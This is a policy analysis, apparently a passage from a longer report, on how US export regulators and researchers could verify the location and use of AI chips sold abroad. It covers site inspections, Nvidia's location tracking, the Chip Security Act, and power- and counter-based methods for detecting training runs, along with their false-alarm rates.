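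A single officer could plausibly visit the largest data centers in Malaysia once a year and count racks. Confirming each chip would take longer, because Megaspeed recorded orders for about 70,000 chips in more than 6,700 servers and racks. GAO found in 2004 that such visits are better at confirming where equipment is than how people use it. The officer might see that the racks were running, but would have to ask the operator to find out who was renting them.

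BIS cannot inspect a site in China without the Chinese government's agreement. Under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, China's Commerce Ministry arranges the visits and its officials attend them. For about two years before late 2022, China allowed almost no visits. In October 2022, BIS introduced a deadline. If a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes it harder to buy American goods. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List.

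The threat had some effect. China began allowing visits again, and in December 2022 BIS took about 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List after checking them. But a company with weeks of notice before a visit can put the expected machines in place and stop any prohibited jobs. This matters for the licensed H200s because BIS has promised to "routinely confirm" what Chinese buyers certify about them. The buyers may accept visits to protect their supply of chips, but the Chinese government can delay or refuse inspections.

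## Whether anyone can tell what a data center is computing

Inspectors need some way to check what a data center's operator tells them its chips are doing. Using instruments in a laboratory, engineers can now usually tell whether a chip is training a model, but they have no comparable method for finding out what the model is for.

### What each party can see

| Party | What it can usually see | What this reveals about training |
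|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Orders, addresses and warranty claims, plus readings from the chips if the owner runs the maker's software | How many chips a buyer could train on, and sometimes how busy they are |
| Server seller | Orders for servers and network equipment, delivery address | Whether the buyer could link thousands of chips for one job |
| Data center owner that rents out only space and power | The building's power use and cooling, traffic on outside connections | The scale of the work, and perhaps its rhythm |
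| Cloud provider | Customers' names and bills, power use, traffic between machines, chip counters | Whether a large job is probably training, and which customer is running it |
| Government with access | Whatever its inspectors may measure, copy or ask about | Potentially everything, if the customer hands over code and data |
| Government without access | Export and company records, satellite images, intelligence | The size and location of the site, but rarely the jobs |

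Chip counters are built-in readings of such things as power use, temperature and how busy the circuits are.

The cloud provider can see more of what a data center is computing than anyone except the customer. Heim, Fist and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers for *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) and found that they often already collected readings on power, networks and chips to run their services well. Of the provider's records, bills are the hardest for a customer to falsify. They show how many chips the customer rented and for how long, which is enough to calculate the most training the customer could have done, but not to tell whether it did any.

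Providers generally can't see their customers' code and data because they design their services to keep these private. Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could probably recognize very large training jobs but could not check the details of a job without seeing its code or data.

### Where the chips are

The simplest thing to verify remotely is a chip's location. One method is to measure how long the chip takes to answer a message. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 5 milliseconds, the message took at most 2.5 milliseconds each way:

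2.5 × 200 = 500 kilometers

The chip could therefore be in southern Malaysia but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometers away. A slow answer proves much less, because a busy network can delay a message even from a nearby chip.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced software that lets data center owners monitor their chips, and stressed that installing it was optional. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which cites Reuters, the software estimates a chip's location from the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers. The estimate is about as accurate as looking up a computer's internet address, which usually gives the right country but may not identify the building.

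On November 30, 2026, Nvidia began requiring newer cloud providers outside the United States to run the previously optional software, now called Fleet Intelligence, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The system covers more than 100,000 data center chips. Tribuna's *Nvidia rastreará la ubicación de sus chips de IA* (2026) says the aim is to verify the chips' exact location, which normally can't be done by measuring delay.

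An answer is useful only if it comes from the right chip. Nvidia offers a daily check, called attestation, in which the chip signs a report with a key stored inside it. This confirms that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. Fleet Intelligence offers attestation for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not for the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, the most powerful Nvidia chip that BIS has been licensing for China.

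Congress may require some form of location check. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would allow inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). It would also require chip makers to report possible diversion and the Commerce Department to study further methods, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece supporting the bill.

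The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. Nvidia's new requirement for cloud providers weakens the claim that tracking may be infeasible, at least for a rough check.

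By July, Senate leaders planned to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three chip-export bills. The Chip Security Act is probably one of the three. Congress had not yet voted on the final defense bill, but it has passed one every year for more than 50 years.

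*Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, treats location checks as a response to smuggling, which is their best use. A check could have flagged the Blackwell rack in Shanghai if its owner had been running the software. It would have found nothing wrong with INF Tech's chips, which were in Jakarta, where the seller had sent them. A House amendment by Representative Huizenga (2026) would go slightly further by directing the Commerce Department to study ways to verify whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip. Detecting illegal access would require information about the chip's users as well as its location.

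### How training differs physically from inference

Training on many chips repeats a cycle with four steps:

1. In the forward pass, the chips run data through the model and compute an output.
2. In the backward pass, they trace the error back through the model, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.
3. The chips exchange their results, and those that finish early wait for the slowest.
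4. In the optimizer update, the chips change the model's numbers. This mostly involves reading and writing memory, so the arithmetic circuits do less and the chip usually draws less power.

Training takes about three times as much arithmetic as inference for the same amount of text, because inference runs only forward passes and training also runs backward passes. That difference alone doesn't identify training, because a busy inference server can process more text and use just as much power.

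The pattern over time is more informative. A large training job alternates between heavy computing and waiting, often about once a second, and does so for weeks. Inference is less regular because users send questions of different lengths at different times.

To use these differences, researchers record many jobs that they already know to be training or something else. Software reduces each recording to a few dozen measurements, such as the average power and how regularly the power rises and falls. A common method, the random forest, then builds several hundred decision trees. Each tree classifies a job as training or not by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the measurements, and the final answer is the one most trees give. The researchers check the method's accuracy on recordings that they did not use to build the trees.

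### Experiments with chips and power meters

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes the broadest of these experiments, which used only the chips' own counters. Nine counters were read once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop part to the B200. The runs included training, inference, and other work such as video processing and scientific simulation. The classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. A classifier built from data on eight of the chip models also worked on the ninth, but one built from data on a single consumer chip was often wrong more than half the time on data center chips.

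These results depend on accurate counter readings, but the owner's software reads the counters, so the owner can falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari say that a government would need chips with tamper-resistant counters and signed readings before it could rely on this method against a hostile owner. A cloud provider monitoring its customers is in a better position because it controls the machines.

An inspector can avoid relying on the owner's software by measuring electricity directly. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. They ran 17 language models, with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters each, and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models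 it was not trained on. The optimizer update was an especially clear sign of training.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead gave the software examples only of permitted work, which meant generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. The examples came from 23.4 hours of recordings on an H200, which also included training. The software then flagged anything that looked different from the examples. It caught at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

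This method would suit a license that lists a few permitted jobs. It suits a commercial cloud less well, because customers bring new programs every day and the inspector would have no recordings of them. An honest omission from the reference recordings can also cause false alarms. When Kimpson left out idle time, the alarm stayed on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. He tested only a small model, with 168 million numbers, on the same chip he had recorded for reference.

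A single meter for the whole building would be simpler and need much less equipment than a clamp on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea on simulated data. The software looks for training's roughly once-a-second cycle and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. In five-minute samples, it found at least 96 percent of training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of samples without a large training run. The meter has to take only two readings a second.

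However, the simulation gave one job 90 percent of the computing power. If the developer in Beijing rented a third of the Norwegian data center, its training cycle would be harder to distinguish from other customers' work. The meter also detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so other equipment with a similar cycle can trigger it. Nobody has published a test of this software on the power supply of a real data center.

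An uncooperative operator makes such methods less reliable, and in the hardest tests by Rahman and Tajdari detection fell below half.

### False alarms

These accuracy figures look less impressive once an official has to act on them. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged about 3.1 percent of other runs. Suppose a cloud provider has 1,000 customers, of whom 10 are training models without saying so. At the same rates:

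10 × 0.989 = about 10 correct alarms

990 × 0.031 = about 31 false alarms

Three-quarters of the customers it flagged would be innocent. Heim and colleagues made the same point in 2024 about older classifiers that were 95 percent accurate. They thought a 5 percent error rate might be too high if every mistake meant reporting a customer to a regulator.

Kimpson's rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours also sounds low, but it applies to a single chip. With a sensor on each of 757 H200s, the expected number would be:

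757 ÷ 8.8 = 86 false alarms an hour

An inspector could dismiss most of these false alarms by ignoring any alarm that affects only one chip, since a large training job would set off hundreds at once. The building meter takes a sample every five minutes, or 288 a day, so its 1 percent false alarm rate produces about three false alarms daily. Waiting for repeated alarms would remove many of these, unless the same equipment kept causing them.

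An alarm is therefore more useful as a reason to ask questions than as proof of a violation. It could count as a red flag under the EAR. If a provider's own software reported a large training job and the provider didn't question the customer, it would find it harder to deny knowledge later.

Training and inference are also becoming harder to tell apart. Developers increasingly train models by having them attempt problems and rewarding good answers, so much of a training run is spent generating text, as in inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that classification may become less reliable as the two kinds of work grow more alike. It adds that more capable inference and fine-tuning could make the distinction less useful for rules anyway.

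### Whether the model is a language model

Even if an inspector established that 800 rented chips were training a model, it would still matter under the November 2026 rule whether the model was a chatbot or a commercial recommender, because commercial recommenders are exempt.

The experiments above don't settle this. All the AI jobs that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded used language models. Rahman and Tajdari trained image models as well, but used their classifier only to determine whether a job was training.

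Other research suggests finer distinctions are possible. Rahman and Tajdari describe a system called WAVE, which identified types of inference job with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. It used 24 detailed counters inside the chip, and reading them increased the running time by 1,200 to 5,300 percent. A one-hour job would take at least 13 hours, so no commercial provider could leave WAVE running. In 2022, another group worked out the structure of neural networks from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable.

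A classifier might therefore recognize an older recommender but would have more difficulty with newer ones built like language models. For those, a provider would probably have to see the code or the finished model.

### What the model is for

Physical measurements help least with the May 2025 statement, which depends on whether a model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, observed that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

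Sometimes even the training data does not reveal what a model is for. A shipping insurer and a naval intelligence unit could buy the same satellite photographs and each train a model to recognize vessels in them. The power use would be identical, and the code might be too. To tell the projects apart, an investigator would need to know who had ordered each model and what they planned to do with it.

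That information comes from contracts, messages and people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how large numbers of chips are used. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that copy traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues think the last three could begin with little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work if employees were loyal or good at lying. The evidence against Cadence also came from people, though through employees' emails rather than an informant.

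### Chips that keep records

Several researchers have proposed having chips or attached devices store evidence for inspectors. In Shavit's 2023 design, an early example, each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights during training. The developer would keep a record of the training, including the data and settings. Inspectors would pick some chips at random, read their snapshots, and rerun parts of the training to check whether the training described in the record produces those weights.

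For large jobs, the inspectors could make do with a small sample. Suppose 2,048 of a data center's 10,000 chips had taken part in a forbidden training run. The chance that 20 randomly chosen chips would include none of them is:

(1 − 0.2048)²⁰ = about 1 percent

If the job had used only one eight-chip server, which could have been enough for the Llama 2 adaptation for Chinese military intelligence, the same sample would include one of its chips less than 2 percent of the time. Shavit acknowledged that his system could not police small-scale training or the use of a model someone had already copied.

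Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) later proposed, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, that secure hardware issue a receipt for each job. A data center could use the receipts to prove that it had not trained a model above a certain size. It would show that none of the listed jobs was part of such a training run, and that together they accounted for all the computing its chips could have done.

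In practice the sum is hard to check. If the Norwegian firm's receipts covered the work of only 1,500 of its 2,000 chips, the other 500 might have been idle or doing undeclared work. A power meter could help show which. But chips in large training runs usually work well below their maximum speed, so the inspector must also know how efficient each declared job should have been. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved research problems.

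Other designs focus on the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would capture the data entering and leaving a cluster so that inspectors could later compare it with the declared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a design that would instead limit the connections between chips. Chips could exchange data quickly within a group of, say, 128, but only slowly with chips outside it. The group could still answer users' questions but could not usefully join a very large training run.

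With such a limit, an inspector would not have to classify jobs, and Scher and Thiergart consider the limit feasible with existing technology. It wouldn't prevent a fine-tuning job that fits inside one group, and it might interfere with lawful work on images and video.

Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until much more research and testing is done. None of these proposals is a condition of the H200 licenses. BIS could add such a condition, but most chips already in China would lack the necessary features.

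### The 2024 proposal to report foreign training

The US government has also considered getting this information from cloud companies. In January 2024, BIS proposed that American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large AI model. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* explains that the proposal also covered foreign resellers of American cloud services. The proposal's stated purpose was to stop foreigners from using these services for cyberattacks and other malicious activity.

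The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would have filled part of the gap that the November 2026 rule leaves, because it covered data centers in the United States. A developer in Beijing could still have rented 10,000 chips in Virginia, but the provider would have had to tell the government about a large training run. The proposal also included "special measures" against certain foreign countries and customers.

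Providers could have met much of the reporting duty with their existing records, because a customer that rents thousands of linked chips for months is easy to notice. But they would have had to rely on the customer to tell them what the model was for.

BIS took comments until April 29, 2024. The training reports were part of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, and BIS appears never to have finalized it.

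### Privacy, security and cost

Cloud customers have good reasons to object to monitoring. A model's design and training data can be very valuable, and a rival or a foreign government might obtain whatever an inspector collects. Rahman and Tajdari reply that their nine counters measure only physical effects and never access the model, the data or the code.

That is reassuring about slow readings, but faster ones can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals to recover the design and even the weights of neural networks. A probe that can tell training from inference might therefore also leak trade secrets. One way to reduce this risk is to collect fewer measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp found their results hardly changed when they kept only one in every 256, and the building meter needs far fewer.

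The security objection is that a monitoring feature could be used to spy on a data center or shut it down. When Nvidia announced its software, it said that its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The monitoring program can only read information, and Nvidia has published its code so that customers can inspect it. These assurances may not satisfy the Chinese government, whose internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected backdoors in the H20 and mentioned American proposals for location tracking. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping monitoring separate from enforcement, for example by requiring several parties to approve any action against a data center.

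How burdensome monitoring is depends mainly on how much the inspector distrusts the owner. Reading the built-in counters takes almost no effort. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, outside probes would need access to the hardware, protection against tampering and probably inspectors who stay on site. The owner of a data center in Malaysia might accept this in return for more American chips. The Chinese government would have to allow American equipment into buildings that it now opens to American officials only by arrangement.

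Baker and colleagues also argue that if checks on use worked, the US could allow some sales that it now bans, and chip companies would earn more. The H200 licenses already allow sales with conditions on use, but those conditions depend mostly on what buyers report about themselves.
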